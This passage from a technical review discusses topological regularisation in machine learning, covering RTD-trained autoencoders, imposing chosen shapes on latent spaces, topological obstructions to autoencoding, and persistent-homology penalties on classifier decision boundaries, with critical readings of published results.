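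RTD also detects the torn ring. Suppose an encoder straightens 100 points, evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, into a chain. No two points are closer in the chain than in the ring, so the combined graph equals the ring's graph, and comparing the ring with it gives no bars. Comparing the chain with the combined graph gives one bar of length 1.69, because the chain lacks the loop that the combined graph contains at distance thresholds from about 0.06 to 1.75. RTD is therefore about 0.84, whereas the topological autoencoder's loss is zero.

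If the bars vanish in every dimension from 1 upwards, in both directions, the two representations have identical barcodes and their features lie at corresponding points. Vanishing one-dimensional bars alone don't guarantee this. For example, if the inputs a, b, c and d sit at successive corners of a square with side 1, and a second representation swaps b and c, the loop visits the inputs in a different order. Every pair is at distance 1 in at least one of the squares, so the combined graph connects all four points at threshold 1 and any loop is filled immediately. It has no component or loop that either square lacks, so the one-dimensional bars vanish. The disagreement appears only as a two-dimensional bar from 1 to 1.41, because each square has a loop that the combined graph has already filled.

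### Autoencoders trained with RTD

In *Learning Topology-Preserving Data Representations*, Trofimov, Cherniavskii and colleagues (2023) added RTD between the inputs and the latent codes to an autoencoder's reconstruction error. The gradient passes through the barcode as it does for any persistence diagram. They also argue that a zero loss in the topological autoencoder guarantees nothing, but Clémot and colleagues later proved that it does guarantee something about connected components.

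The RTD autoencoder preserves the global arrangement of the data better than earlier nonlinear methods. The measures include the linear correlation between pairwise distances before and after compression, and triplet accuracy, the proportion of triples of points whose three distances keep their order of size. However, PCA, a simple linear method, does better on both measures in one of the comparisons.

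Later work on RTD losses has mostly refined the measure. The faster loss in *RTD-Lite* also omits the RTD autoencoder's first few epochs of training on reconstruction alone. *Symmetric Divergence and Normalized Similarity* (2026) introduces a symmetric version and tests it by compressing COIL-20, a set of photographs of rotating objects, and Fashion-MNIST to 16 dimensions. The following results, from one of these tests, compare an autoencoder trained with ordinary RTD to one trained with a variant called Max-RTD.

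| Measure | RTD loss | Max-RTD loss |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of pairwise distances | 0.942 | 0.924 |
| Triplet accuracy | 0.893 | 0.879 |
| Wasserstein distance for components | 40.1 | 32.3 |
| RTD | 1.28 | 1.17 |

Max-RTD matches the components more closely but preserves distances slightly less well. The difference in RTD is well within the reported variation of 0.3 to 0.4. According to the paper, its symmetric version is unlikely to outperform the others dramatically, because they all use similar principles. The choice among them may therefore depend more on running time than on quality.

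### Aligning two modalities or two networks

RTD requires only distances within each representation, so it can compare vectors from different networks or even from different kinds of data. Huang (2025), in *Topology-Aware CLIP Few-shot Learning*, applied it to CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions to place both in a shared space. To classify an image, CLIP compares its vector with a text vector for each class name. Huang adapted the model to new classes from a few labelled images, keeping both encoders frozen and learning only a correction to each text vector. The loss is

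$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\, \mathrm{RTD}(\text{images}, \text{texts}),$$

where the first term is the usual cross-entropy and the second compares the images in a batch with the text vectors of their classes.

Huang reports a modest average gain of 1 to 2 per cent in accuracy over related methods on six datasets. Results from a few labelled images can vary with the choice of images. The correspondence is also less natural than in an autoencoder. All images of a class share a single text vector, so two photographs of cats in the same batch have text vectors at distance 0 but image vectors that are farther apart. Correcting the text vectors cannot remove this disagreement, so the value of the loss depends on how the batch is composed. Zhang and colleagues earlier aligned CLIP's image and text vectors using components alone, and Huang's loss extends this idea to the higher-dimensional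 disagreements that RTD measures.

In knowledge distillation, a small student network learns to imitate a larger teacher. Huang cites TopoKD, by Kim and colleagues (2024), which matches persistence images of the two networks. A persistence image turns a diagram into a fixed-size grid of numbers, so that an ordinary loss can compare two of them. Like the diagram, it doesn't record which point is which. A student that had swapped b and c in the four-input example would have the same persistence image as its teacher, so other terms in the loss have to keep each input in the right place. RTD could use the correspondence between points directly, because the teacher and student receive the same inputs.

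### Loops hidden by noise in many dimensions

All these losses take the distances between inputs as their standard, and noise can make those distances nearly useless. Suppose n-dimensional data consist of clean points $p_i$ plus independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate. Then, on average,

$$\|x_i - x_j\|^2 \approx \|p_i - p_j\|^2 + 2n\sigma^2.$$

Adding noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ to the ring of 100 points in 10,000 dimensions increases every squared distance by about 200. Neighbours that were 0.06 apart are now typically 14.14 apart, and a distance of 1.75, at which the clean loop filled, becomes about 14.25. The gap between these two distances shrinks from 1.69 to about 0.11. Random variation in a single distance has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so the loop no longer stands out from accidental ones. Yet in the plane of the ring, the noise displaces each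 point by only about 0.1 along each axis, and a plot of that plane would show the ring clearly.

A loss that preserved the noisy distances would therefore preserve mostly noise. The spanning tree would also join nearly arbitrary pairs of points, because the noise varies the squared distances by about 2.8, while the ring varies them by at most 4.

Compared with the original topological autoencoder, TopoAE++ roughly halved the diagram distance on the cell-cycle data, but reduced it by a factor of about 100 for running and over 400 for the duck. High dimension may partly explain the cell-cycle result. Clémot and colleagues note that cells on the loop are far apart because the data has so many dimensions, and that the TopoAE++ plot is a compromise between preserving components and preserving the loop.

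Damrich, Berens and Kobak propose spectral distances for such data, which measure how well two points are connected through a graph of near neighbours. A single distance distorted by noise therefore has less influence. A preservation loss could in principle use spectral distances for the input without a new gradient, because the input distances are constant during training. The latent distances would then need a compatible scale.

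### Torsion

Persistent homology also normally loses torsion, which occurs when a loop can't be filled but some multiple of it can. The loss comes from using coefficients in a field, most often the field of two elements, in which going round a loop twice counts as zero. With integer coefficients, going round twice differs from not going round at all.

The edge of a Möbius strip, a band with a half twist, is one closed curve that runs round the band twice. Researchers call points arranged along this edge a double loop. At a small threshold, the points form one long loop. At a larger threshold, the band between the two strands fills in, and the long loop becomes twice the loop through the middle of the band. With coefficients in the field of two elements, twice a loop is zero, so the diagram shows the long loop dying and a new one being born at the same threshold. Over the field of three elements,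 twice a loop isn't zero, so the diagram shows one loop that survives. One diagram isn't enough to tell which features depend on the choice of field, but comparing diagrams over two fields can expose the torsion.

Walch (2025), in *Torsion in Persistent Homology and Neural Networks*, asked whether autoencoders reproduce torsion. The autoencoders compressed three-dimensional double and triple loops into a two-dimensional latent space and then reconstructed them. The latent codes could not contain the torsion, because persistence diagrams in the plane do not depend on the coefficient field, so the decoder had to recreate it. A nonlinear decoder can sometimes do this, but Walch proves that a linear one can't.

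Walch trained a plain autoencoder, a topological autoencoder and an RTD autoencoder 40 times each. All three reproduced the double loop's torsion in some runs. The RTD autoencoder did so most often, in 25 runs, and its lowest reconstruction error was 0.000066, compared with 0.0010 for the topological autoencoder and 0.0019 for the plain one. It also used a different learning rate schedule, so the RTD loss may not explain all of the difference. None of the three reproduced the triple loop's torsion.

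Walch concludes that a low RTD loss is a poor indicator of torsion, since only one of the three runs with the lowest RTD loss had torsion. All three runs with the lowest reconstruction error had it. But 25 of the 40 runs had torsion, so neither count would be unusual for three runs picked at random. The conclusion is mathematically reasonable because none of these losses measures torsion, but the experiment is too small to show how RTD loss and torsion are related.

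Torsion is also very fragile. Walch removed it from a triple loop by moving 10 of its 600 points. In another test, two noisy copies of a triple loop looked almost identical, but the algorithm found the torsion of a double loop in one and of a triple loop in the other. A training loss meant to preserve torsion would therefore need a much more stable way of measuring it.

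## Imposing a chosen shape on a latent space

Noise can make the distances between inputs nearly useless as a target, but a designer sometimes already knows the shape of the data. For example, cells that grow and divide repeat the same stages, so measurements of many such cells should form a loop. *Topologically Regularized Data Embeddings* (Vandaele, Kang and colleagues, 2021) turns this kind of knowledge into loss terms for dimensionality reduction. It starts with an ordinary embedding loss, such as the reconstruction error of PCA, and adds $\lambda$ times a function of the persistence diagram of the low-dimensional points, without using the diagram of the inputs.

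### Choosing which features to reward

The loss is a variant of the one by Brüel-Gabrielsson and colleagues. With the features of one dimension again ordered from most to least persistent, it adds up the persistences from rank i to rank j:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{topo}} = \mu \sum_{k=i}^{j} (d_k - b_k), \qquad \mu \in \{1, -1\}.$$

With $\mu = 1$, training shrinks the selected features, and with $\mu = -1$ it enlarges them. The component that never dies has rank 1, so losses for components start at rank 2.

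| Desired shape | Features | Ranks | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One connected piece | Components | All from 2 | Shrinks them |
| At least two clusters | Components | 2 | Enlarges it |
| A loop | Loops | 1 | Enlarges it |
| Three branches | Components among points away from the centre | 3 | Enlarges it |

Vandaele and colleagues use the alpha filtration, which is fast to compute in the plane. Its thresholds are squared radii. As before, the small examples below use full distances as thresholds.

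The loss for two clusters has the weakness that it can separate a single point from the rest, which is topologically correct but not what people would normally call two clusters. For the points 0, 1, 3 and 7, the component of rank 2 dies at 4, so a descent step moves only the points at 3 and 7, and drives them apart. This leaves a group of three and a stray point. Training on a larger cloud also pulled one point away from all the others.

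The remedy is to compute the loss on small random samples of the cloud. Suppose a cloud has 100 points and each sample contains 10. A single outlier appears in only a tenth of the samples, so moving it away rarely lowers the loss. Separating a group of 20 points usually does lower it, because about 90 per cent of the samples include at least one of them. Vandaele and colleagues obtained two sizeable clusters using samples of a tenth of the points.

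Branches are harder, because a straight row of points and a Y can have the same diagram. Take a Y with a central point and three arms, each with points at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 from the centre. All 12 merges happen at distance 1, exactly as in a row of 13 evenly spaced points. To distinguish the two shapes, Vandaele and colleagues remove the points near the middle, keeping only those whose distance from the cloud's average position is at least a quarter of the largest such distance. The Y loses its central point, so its three arms join at about 1.73. Removing the three middle points of the row leaves two pieces.

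| Shape without its middle | Rank 2 dies at | Rank 3 dies at |
|---|---|---|
| Y | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Row | 4 | 1 |

Enlarging the component of rank 3 therefore favours three arms over two. A second term shrinks all the components of the full cloud, which keeps the arms attached at the centre.

### Results on circles, cells and a karate club

The synthetic test used 50 points on a circle of radius 1, hidden by noise in 500 dimensions. PCA produced a plane tilted slightly away from the circle's plane, because each noisy coordinate contributed a little. In the PCA plane, the loop had a persistence of 0.15, measured in squared radii, compared with just under 1 for a clean circle. Adding the loop loss raised the persistence to 0.75 and increased the reconstruction error only from 0.063 to 0.066. Evidently, many planes reconstruct the data almost equally well, and the topological term favors one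 that shows the circle.

Training on the loop loss without the reconstruction error reached a persistence of only 0.35, even though persistence was then almost the only objective. The reconstruction error probably helps training find the right plane because it depends on all the points, whereas the gradient of a loop comes from only a few.

The other tests used two sets of single-cell measurements and a social network. One set covers 264 cells at different stages of the cell cycle, and the other covers 154 cells that develop along a branching path. The network records friendships among 34 members of a karate club with two rival factions. Vandaele and colleagues judged the two-dimensional embeddings by training a simple model to predict known labels from the positions of the points. They averaged the scores over 100 random splits of the data.

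| Data | Shape imposed | Score | Embedding loss only | Topological loss only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy circle | Loop | $r^2$ | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Cell cycle | Loop | Accuracy | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Branching cells | Three branches | Accuracy | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Karate club | Two clusters | Accuracy | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

The benefit is clear only for the synthetic circle. For the cells, the gains are 0.02 and 0.03, while the scores vary by 0.07 to 0.08 between splits. For the karate club, the loss moved the two factions farther apart in the plot, but the ordinary embedding already had them on different sides.

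Accuracy may understate the benefit for the cell cycle, since a biologist would want to read off how far each cell has advanced through it. The most persistent loop in the plain PCA plot arose by chance, and projecting the cells onto it put most of them on a single edge. With the loop loss, the main loop ran through all three groups of stages, and the cells advanced along it more continuously.

### When the chosen shape is wrong

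A loss that rewards loops might produce a loop in data that have none. Vandaele and colleagues tested this with deliberately wrong priors, and the outcome depended on how freely the method could move the points.

On the noisy circle, they replaced the loop loss with one that enlarges the second-largest loop, and then with the loss for three branches. Both embeddings still showed one circle and little else. PCA can only project the data onto a plane, and no such projection of these data shows a convincing Y.

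UMAP adjusts the coordinates of each point separately, so it has far more freedom. Vandaele and colleagues used it to impose a loop on the branching cell data, whose true shape is a Y.

| Weight $\lambda$ | Result after 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|
| 1 | No lasting effect |
| 10 | A faint loop |
| 100 | A prominent loop |
| Topological loss only | A prominent loop |

The loss can therefore create a false loop, and a weight ten times the original setting was enough to do so. Some signs did suggest that the loop was false. At $\lambda = 100$, most cells stayed clumped and only a minority formed the ring. The UMAP loss also rose while the topological loss kept falling, so the two objectives conflicted.

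Vandaele and colleagues suggest that users look for such signs, but they don't specify a test based on them. One possible control is to apply the same loss, with the same weight, to artificial data that resemble the real data but contain no loop. If the resulting loop is just as persistent, the loop in the real embedding is not evidence that the real data contain one.

### A wing in a gust

Measuring the data's shape first makes a wrong choice less likely. Smith, Fukami and colleagues (2023) did this in *A Cyclic Perspective on Transient Gust Encounters Through the Lens of Persistent Homology*, for the flow of water around a flat-plate wing towed through an upward jet. The flow separated at the leading edge, where a vortex grew and then drifted off. The encounter happens only once, so it isn't periodic, but the flow ends in nearly the same state as it began.

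Each of 800 snapshots records the local rotation of the flow on a grid of 200 by 120 points, so the encounter traces a path through a space of 24,000 dimensions. The persistence diagram of this path shows one dominant loop, born at about 50 and filled at about 375. Smith and colleagues treated the smaller loops as noise and chose a circle as the target.

They then trained an autoencoder with encoder f, decoder g and two latent dimensions on

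$$\mathcal{L} = \|q - g(f(q))\| + \beta_s\, \mathrm{dist}\big(f(q), S\big) + \beta_p\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{loop}},$$

where q is a snapshot and S is the target circle. The distance term pulls every code onto the circle but doesn't prescribe where on it the code should lie. Codes crowded onto half of the circle would satisfy it perfectly. The loop term prevents this by requiring a minimum persistence for the loop that the codes form. Most of the shaping thus comes from an ordinary geometric distance, while persistent homology supplies the choice of target and a safeguard.

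The codes went round the circle in the order of the experiment, from the undisturbed state through gust entry and vortex shedding to recovery. The angle of a code therefore indicates the stage of the encounter. This is the most interesting result, because the loss does not use the time of a snapshot. The order must have come from the similarity of successive snapshots and the need to reconstruct them.

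With two latent numbers, the autoencoder's reconstruction was about as accurate as that of proper orthogonal decomposition, a linear method, with ten. Smith and colleagues conclude that the simple latent space reduces accuracy only slightly. But a nonlinear network would probably beat a linear method anyway, and they don't test their conclusion against the same autoencoder trained without the two shape terms.

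They next trained one autoencoder on six encounters that differed in the wing's angle to the flow and the strength of the gust. The persistence diagram of all six together had six prominent loops, and they changed the target to six circles in three dimensions.

| Latent coordinate | Meaning | Origin of the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Angle around the circle | Stage of the encounter | Emerged in training |
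| Height of the circle | Angle of the wing | Chosen by the researchers |
| Radius of the circle | How strongly the gust disturbs the flow | Chosen by the researchers, in proportion to each loop's persistence in the data |

The height of a code indicates the wing's angle only because Smith and colleagues imposed that relationship. A stronger test is whether the coordinates remain meaningful between and beyond the training cases. The researchers drew a new circle between those for 5 and 15 degrees, and the decoder produced a plausible flow around a wing at about 10 degrees, although they had no measurement at 10 degrees to check it against.

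Smith and colleagues also encoded a measured gust that the network had not seen. Its peak speed equaled the wing's own speed, while the strongest training gust had peaked at 0.71 of the wing's speed. The decoder reproduced the size and position of the main vortex reasonably well. The new gust's codes fell between those of the training gusts with peaks of 0.50 and 0.71, and they infer that a gust's average speed matters more than its peak. This fits the new gust's smoother profile, whose average is half its peak. However, a network often maps unfamiliar inputs into the range of codes it learned in training, and a single test case can't separate the two explanations.

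### Reshaping an autoencoder after training

Sometimes the autoencoder already exists, and its users can run it but not retrain it. Carrière, Theveneau and Lacombe (2024), in *Diffeomorphic interpolation for efficient persistence-based topological optimization*, reshape the latent space of such a model from outside. If E is the encoder, D the decoder and $\varphi$ any invertible map of the latent space, then

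$$(D \circ \varphi^{-1}) \circ (\varphi \circ E) = D \circ E.$$

The encoder $\varphi \circ E$ and decoder $D \circ \varphi^{-1}$ give the same reconstructions as $E$ and $D$, but $\varphi$ moves the codes. The designer can choose $\varphi$ to give the codes a better shape.

Ordinary topological descent can't provide such a map. At each step it moves a few of the existing codes but doesn't define how any other point in the space moves, so it can't process a new input. Carrière and colleagues therefore extend each gradient to a smooth field of movements over the whole latent space, so that codes near a selected point move along with it. They used a smoothing width of 0.3 for photographs. At that width, if only one point is selected, a code 0.3 away moves about 61 per cent as far as that point, and a code 0.9 away moves about 1 per cent as far.

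The program stores the field from every step, so it can apply the same sequence of fields to a new code, or follow the sequence backwards to return a point to the original latent space. A user can pick a point on the reshaped ring, send it back and decode it. In the published example, this produced sharp images, while decoding the same points directly produced blurred ones.

The experiments used photographs of five objects on a turntable, with 288 images per object and a separate small variational autoencoder for each. A sixth dataset described how DNA is folded in 1,171 cells at different stages of the cell cycle. The loss enlarged the most persistent loop. The table gives the correlation between each code's angle around the centre of the latent space and the object's true angle or, for the cells, an independent indicator of the cell's stage.

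| Data | Original latent space | Reshaped latent space |
|---|---|---|
| Duck | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Cat | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Pig | 0.17 | 0.76 |
| Vase | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Teapot | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Cells | 0.79 | 0.84 |

The correlation rose in every case, but apart from the pig the gains were between 0.05 and 0.07. The teapot's correlation was still only 0.39, so enlarging a loop doesn't ensure that the codes run round it in the right order. The measure is crude, since an ordinary correlation treats 1 degree and 359 degrees as far apart. The test sets were also noisy copies of the training data, so the scores are weak evidence of performance on photographs from new angles.

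Besides enlarging a loop, Carrière and colleagues tried to match the cells' diagram to a target diagram with a single loop. This left the correlation almost unchanged, at 0.794 compared with 0.792.

Invertibility keeps the reconstructions intact, but it also limits which shapes are possible. A continuous, invertible map of the plane can't uncross a figure eight or open out a ring that the encoder has flattened into a line. Carrière and colleagues show examples of both, in which the reshaped codes either still had no loop or formed one that mixed up different angles. Fixing such a latent space requires changing the encoder.

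### Shapes that a latent space can't hold

Even a new encoder cannot produce some shapes if the latent space has too few dimensions. A circle needs at least two latent dimensions, even though a single angle specifies each position on it, because no continuous encoder can map every point of a circle to a different number.

To see why, let $f(\theta)$ be the code of the point at angle $\theta$, and compare each point with the one opposite:

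$$h(\theta) = f(\theta) - f(\theta + \pi).$$

Suppose a continuous encoder maps a circle to a one-dimensional latent space, and let $h(\theta)$ be the code of the point at angle $\theta$ minus the code of the opposite point. Rotating by half a turn swaps the two points, so $h(\theta + \pi) = -h(\theta)$. Since $h$ is continuous, it must be zero somewhere, which means that two opposite points have the same code. The decoder therefore gives both the same output. On a circle of radius 1 the two points are 2 apart, so the output is at least 1 away from one of them, however large the network is. The Borsuk-Ulam theorem extends this result to a sphere and a two-dimensional latent space.

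In *Topological Obstructions to Autoencoding*, Batson, Haaf and colleagues (2021) found that training concentrated this unavoidable error in a small region. On evenly spaced points around a circle, an autoencoder with one latent dimension cut the circle at an arbitrary place and reconstructed the rest well. Near the cut, the squared error was about 1,000 times that of a typical point. Similarly, with two latent dimensions, the network punctured a sphere at one spot. If the training data were sparse in one part of the circle, the cut moved there, because fewer points then had large errors.

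This matters for anomaly detection, which flags inputs that an autoencoder reconstructs badly. Batson and colleagues study the problem in particle physics, where the possible energies and momenta of the particles from a collision form a high-dimensional sphere. An ordinary event near the puncture is reconstructed badly and so looks anomalous.

No topological loss can remove the obstruction. A loss that rewards loops has zero gradient for points on a line, so the designer has to provide an extra dimension. Smith and colleagues, for example, used two dimensions for a single circle. Batson and colleagues reconstructed the circle almost perfectly with two latent dimensions, but their inputs also had two dimensions. The network could therefore copy every input, including points far from the circle, and an autoencoder that does this is useless for finding anomalies.

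### Building the shape into the network

Alternatively, a designer can make the latent space itself a circle, for instance by dividing the encoder's two-dimensional output by its length so that every code lies at distance 1 from the origin. *Enhancing anomaly detection with topology-aware autoencoders* (2025) recommends matching the latent space to the known topology of the data in this way. The codes then have no spare dimension for representing outliers, and the obstruction disappears because circular data fits onto a circular latent space. In a variational autoencoder, the designer can instead choose a prior concentrated on the desired shape, and the training objective encourages the codes to follow that prior.

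A fixed latent shape holds exactly for every input, including new ones, and needs no persistent homology during training. However, the codes may not cover all of it. On a circle, for example, an encoder can still crowd them onto an arc. The designer must also specify the whole shape, whereas a topological loss can favor one loop and let the data determine the rest.

The two approaches differ most when the designer chooses the wrong shape. If the topological loss has a moderate weight, the embedding loss can keep the data from being forced into that shape, as it did for the branching cells at $\lambda = 1$. A circular latent space is fixed in advance, so the encoder has to fit the data onto a circle. With Y-shaped data, it would have to tear the Y apart or lay one arm over another, because a circle has no point where three arms can meet.

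## Penalising complicated decision boundaries

A topological loss can also act on a classifier's output instead of a cloud of representations. In a two-class problem, the classifier gives each input x a score f(x), whose sign decides the class. The decision boundary is the set of inputs with score zero. A classifier that fits a few mislabelled training points often creates small regions of one class inside a larger region of the other, and each small region adds a separate piece to the boundary. *A Topological Regularizer for Classifiers via Persistent Homology* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2018) introduced a penalty on these extra pieces.

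### The cost of removing a piece

The number of pieces doesn't work as a loss because small changes to the weights leave it constant, so it has no gradient. Chen and colleagues instead measure the robustness of each piece, which is the size of the smallest change to the scores that removes it. The size of a change is the largest amount by which it alters any single score.

One can remove an island of positive scores by lowering its peak to zero, so that it disappears, or by raising the scores along a path to another positive region, so that the two join. The best path is the one whose lowest score is highest, and that lowest point is a saddle of the function.

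Persistent homology finds both the peak and the saddle. The filtration adds inputs in order from the highest score to the lowest. An island is born at the score of its peak, b, and dies at the score of the saddle, d, where it merges with a region that has a higher peak. If b is positive and d is negative, the island is separate at score zero, and its robustness is

$$\rho = \min\{|b|, |d|\}.$$

Running the same procedure on −f finds islands of negative scores. The penalty is the sum of the squared robustness values:

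$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{topo}} = \sum_c \rho(c)^2.$$

The sum leaves out the most robust piece, because a classifier that predicts both classes needs at least one piece of boundary. Carrière and colleagues give a version without the square.

### An island and a genuine cluster

Suppose the scores lie between −1 and 1 and the positive class has a large main region with a peak of 0.95. A mislabelled point has produced an island with a peak of 0.2 in a region where the scores are otherwise about −0.8. A genuine second cluster has a peak of 0.9, and the saddle between it and the main region has a score of −0.1.

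| Feature | Peak | Saddle | Robustness | Squared penalty | Effect of a descent step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Island | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.04 | Lowers the peak |
| Second cluster | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | Raises the saddle |

The penalty removes the island and joins the second cluster to the main region. If gradient descent acts directly on the scores, a step of size 0.1 lowers the peak from 0.2 to 0.16 and raises the saddle from −0.1 to −0.08. Each later step moves a score by a fifth of its remaining distance to zero, so the squared penalty alone brings the score close to zero but never across it. Without the square, the gradient has constant size, and the peak reaches zero after two steps.

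Total persistence, which Carrière and colleagues mention as an alternative, would not distinguish the two features. Both have a persistence of 1, and descent would lower both peaks and raise both saddles.

Robustness depends on only two scores, not on how many training points an island contains, so only the task loss can account for that number. Lowering the peak of a cluster with 200 correctly labelled points would raise the task loss considerably, while no longer fitting one mislabelled point would raise it only slightly. Joining two clusters is harmless if the gap between them is empty, but if a thin band of the other class runs through the gap, joining them misclassifies part of the band.

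The penalty can also make noise worse. If the classifier fits a mislabelled point confidently, with a peak of 0.9 and a saddle of −0.1, descent builds a bridge from the main region to that point. The point keeps its wrong class, and the inputs along the bridge now receive it too. The main illustration by Chen and colleagues has this structure, with a small loop in the boundary that exists because of only a few training points. The loop's extreme score is −0.55, while the nearby saddle has a score of 0.21. The saddle's score is closer to zero, so descent changes the saddle and connects the loop to the main boundary through what they call a pipe.

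The penalty therefore removes noise most reliably when the classifier fits it weakly. It can damage real structure when a genuine cluster has low scores or when only a narrow band separates it from another cluster. Between these cases, a small difference in scores can change the outcome. With a saddle at −0.3, for example, gradient descent removes an island with a peak of 0.29 but joins one with a peak of 0.31 to the main region.

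### Computing the penalty on a graph

Finding every peak and saddle of a continuous function is impractical, since even a simple mixture of Gaussians can have exponentially many. Chen and colleagues therefore evaluate the classifier only at the vertices of a graph. They use a 300 by 300 grid in two dimensions, and in higher dimensions they join each training point to its three nearest neighbours. The program sorts the vertices by score and tracks components as they merge, much as Kruskal's algorithm does with edges. As before, the gradient exists because a small change to the scores alters neither the pairing nor the choice between peak and saddle, provided that no two vertices have the same absolute score and none has score zero.

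On a nearest-neighbour graph, every peak and saddle is a training point, so raising the saddle from −0.1 to above zero changes the predicted class of a training input. If that input's label is negative, the change increases the task loss. If the label is positive, joining the regions corrects an error and reduces both losses. On a grid, the saddle may lie away from the training data, where the task loss has little influence.

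Chen and colleagues applied the penalty to kernel logistic regression, which predicts a probability p from an input's similarity to each training point. They used p − 0.5 as the score. The gradient of a piece's penalty with respect to the weights is then proportional to

$$(2p - 1)\,p\,(1 - p),$$

where p is the probability at the selected peak or saddle. This factor is largest when p is about 0.79 or 0.21, and at 0.99 it is only about a tenth as large. If the classifier is nearly certain at both the peak and the saddle, the penalty hardly acts, even though such a piece has the highest cost.

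For K classes, each class k has its own function, which is the highest probability among the other classes minus the probability of class k. This function is negative where the classifier predicts class k. The program computes persistence for all K functions at every iteration and adds up the penalties.

### Error rates and label noise

The experiments covered synthetic data, six datasets from the UCI repository and two biomedical datasets, one of protein measurements from kidney cancer (KIRC) and one of brain scans recorded during six tasks (fMRI). The baselines were nearest neighbours, logistic regression, a support vector machine, kernel logistic regression with ordinary penalties, and two classifiers with geometric penalties, Euler's Elastica (EE) and Differential Geometric Regularization (DGR). DGR penalises small oscillations in the boundary. Chen and colleagues split each dataset into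 six folds, tested on each in turn and chose the settings by cross-validation on the other five. The table gives test errors in per cent.

| Data | Examples | Kernel logistic regression | With topological penalty | Best of the other five methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blobs | 500 | 7.80 | 7.20 | 7.41 |
| Moons | 500 | 18.83 | 18.63 | 19.00 |
| Moons, no label noise | 1,000 | 17.80 | 17.60 | 17.90 |
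| Moons, 5% label noise | 1,000 | 19.00 | 19.00 | 19.29 |
| Moons, 10% label noise | 1,000 | 20.00 | 19.70 | 19.19 |
| Moons, 20% label noise | 1,000 | 19.50 | 19.40 | 19.40 |
| SPECT | 267 | 18.31 | 17.54 | 16.38 |
| Congress | 435 | 4.12 | 4.58 | 4.13 |
| Molecular | 106 | 19.10 | 12.62 | 16.32 |
| Cancer | 286 | 29.00 | 28.31 | 28.64 |
| Vertebral | 310 | 12.56 | 12.24 | 13.56 |
| Energy | 768 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
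| KIRC | 243 | 31.38 | 26.81 | 28.87 |
| fMRI | 1,092 | 34.07 | 33.24 | 31.32 |

Kernel logistic regression is the most informative baseline because it is the same classifier without the topological penalty. The penalty lowers the error on eleven datasets, leaves it unchanged on two and raises it on one. But only two of the reductions exceed one percentage point, and both are on small datasets. The penalty results in about 7 fewer errors on the 106 molecular examples and about 11 fewer on the 243 KIRC examples.

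The published averages make the penalty look better than the individual results do. The published average error of kernel logistic regression on synthetic data is 21.63 per cent, but the six individual results average 17.16 per cent, only 0.24 points above the average with the penalty. On the UCI data, the published average with the penalty is 11.80 per cent, but the individual results average 12.64 per cent.

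Chen and colleagues' method is relatively stable under label noise, as they conclude, but so is the same classifier without the penalty. As label noise rose from 0 to 20 per cent, the error rose from 17.6 to 19.4 per cent with the penalty and from 17.8 to 19.5 without it. The error of the geometric classifiers rose much more, from 17.9 to 30.6 per cent for EE and from 19.2 to 30.2 for DGR. The stability therefore seems to come from kernel logistic regression. The moons data are also a favourable test, since a boundary in one piece can separate the two interlocking crescents.

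Chen and colleagues did not test any deep networks. The survey *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* also notes this and calls for further experiments.

### Dependence on the scale of the scores

Halving every score leaves all predictions unchanged but cuts the squared penalty to a quarter. A classifier can therefore reduce the penalty by becoming less confident everywhere, without simplifying its boundary. Chen and colleagues limit this effect by using probabilities, which cap each piece's contribution to the penalty at 0.25. The task loss also usually falls as correct predictions become more confident.

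Nigmetov, Krishnapriyan and colleagues (2020), in *Topological Regularization via Persistence-Sensitive Optimization*, showed how serious the problem can become in a neural network. They trained a five-layer network in the ordinary way, then took 30 steps on a related loss alone, the sum of squared persistences below a cutoff. The network's whole function moved towards a constant, including the large features the loss was meant to preserve. The gradient constrained only a few peaks and saddles, but updating the shared weights changed the function everywhere. Adding a reward for large features either had no effect or made the scores explode.

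The alternative first computes a simplified function g, which is the current function f with the small features flattened. It then trains the network to reduce the squared difference between f and g at every vertex of the graph. This difference gives a gradient across each small bump instead of only at its peak, and penalising it holds the large features in place. Training alternates between ordinary epochs and short topological phases, which begin when the validation loss rises.

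For several classes, Nigmetov and colleagues use a single confidence function, the highest output minus the second highest. They remove every graph edge between points with different predicted classes, so each region with a single predicted class becomes a separate component. The persistence of the region's highest peak is then its height above zero. If we treat the score in the example above as the difference between two outputs, the island has a persistence of 0.2 and the genuine cluster has 0.9. A cutoff of 0.5 flattens the island and keeps the cluster, whatever the score at the saddle. However, a mislabelled point with a confidence of 0.9 would also survive the cutoff.

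To test this on noisy labels, they drew 1,000 points from each of three Gaussian clusters and shuffled 20 per cent of the labels. A network with five hidden layers of 100 units had overfitted by epoch 450. From then on, they simplified the function after every epoch, keeping only the three most persistent peaks, and the validation loss fell by over 20 per cent. This test favoured the method because the researchers supplied the correct number of clusters.

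They also trained networks of the same size on seven UCI classification datasets, using the validation loss as the cutoff. The following accuracies are averages over at least five runs.

| Dataset | No regularisation | Penalty on squared weights | Topological simplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin cancer | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Wine | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Semeion | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
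| Vertebral | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Wireless | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| SPECT | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Letter recognition | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

Topological simplification does better than the penalty on squared weights on four datasets, equally well on two and worse on one, with an average gain of about 0.9 percentage points. It also had four settings to tune instead of one, with 240 to 360 combinations per dataset, and Nigmetov and colleagues report the best result. The experiments show that a topological penalty on the output function can work with multilayer networks, but the networks were small and fully connected, so the results are weak evidence about large image or language models.

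### Boundaries between the training points

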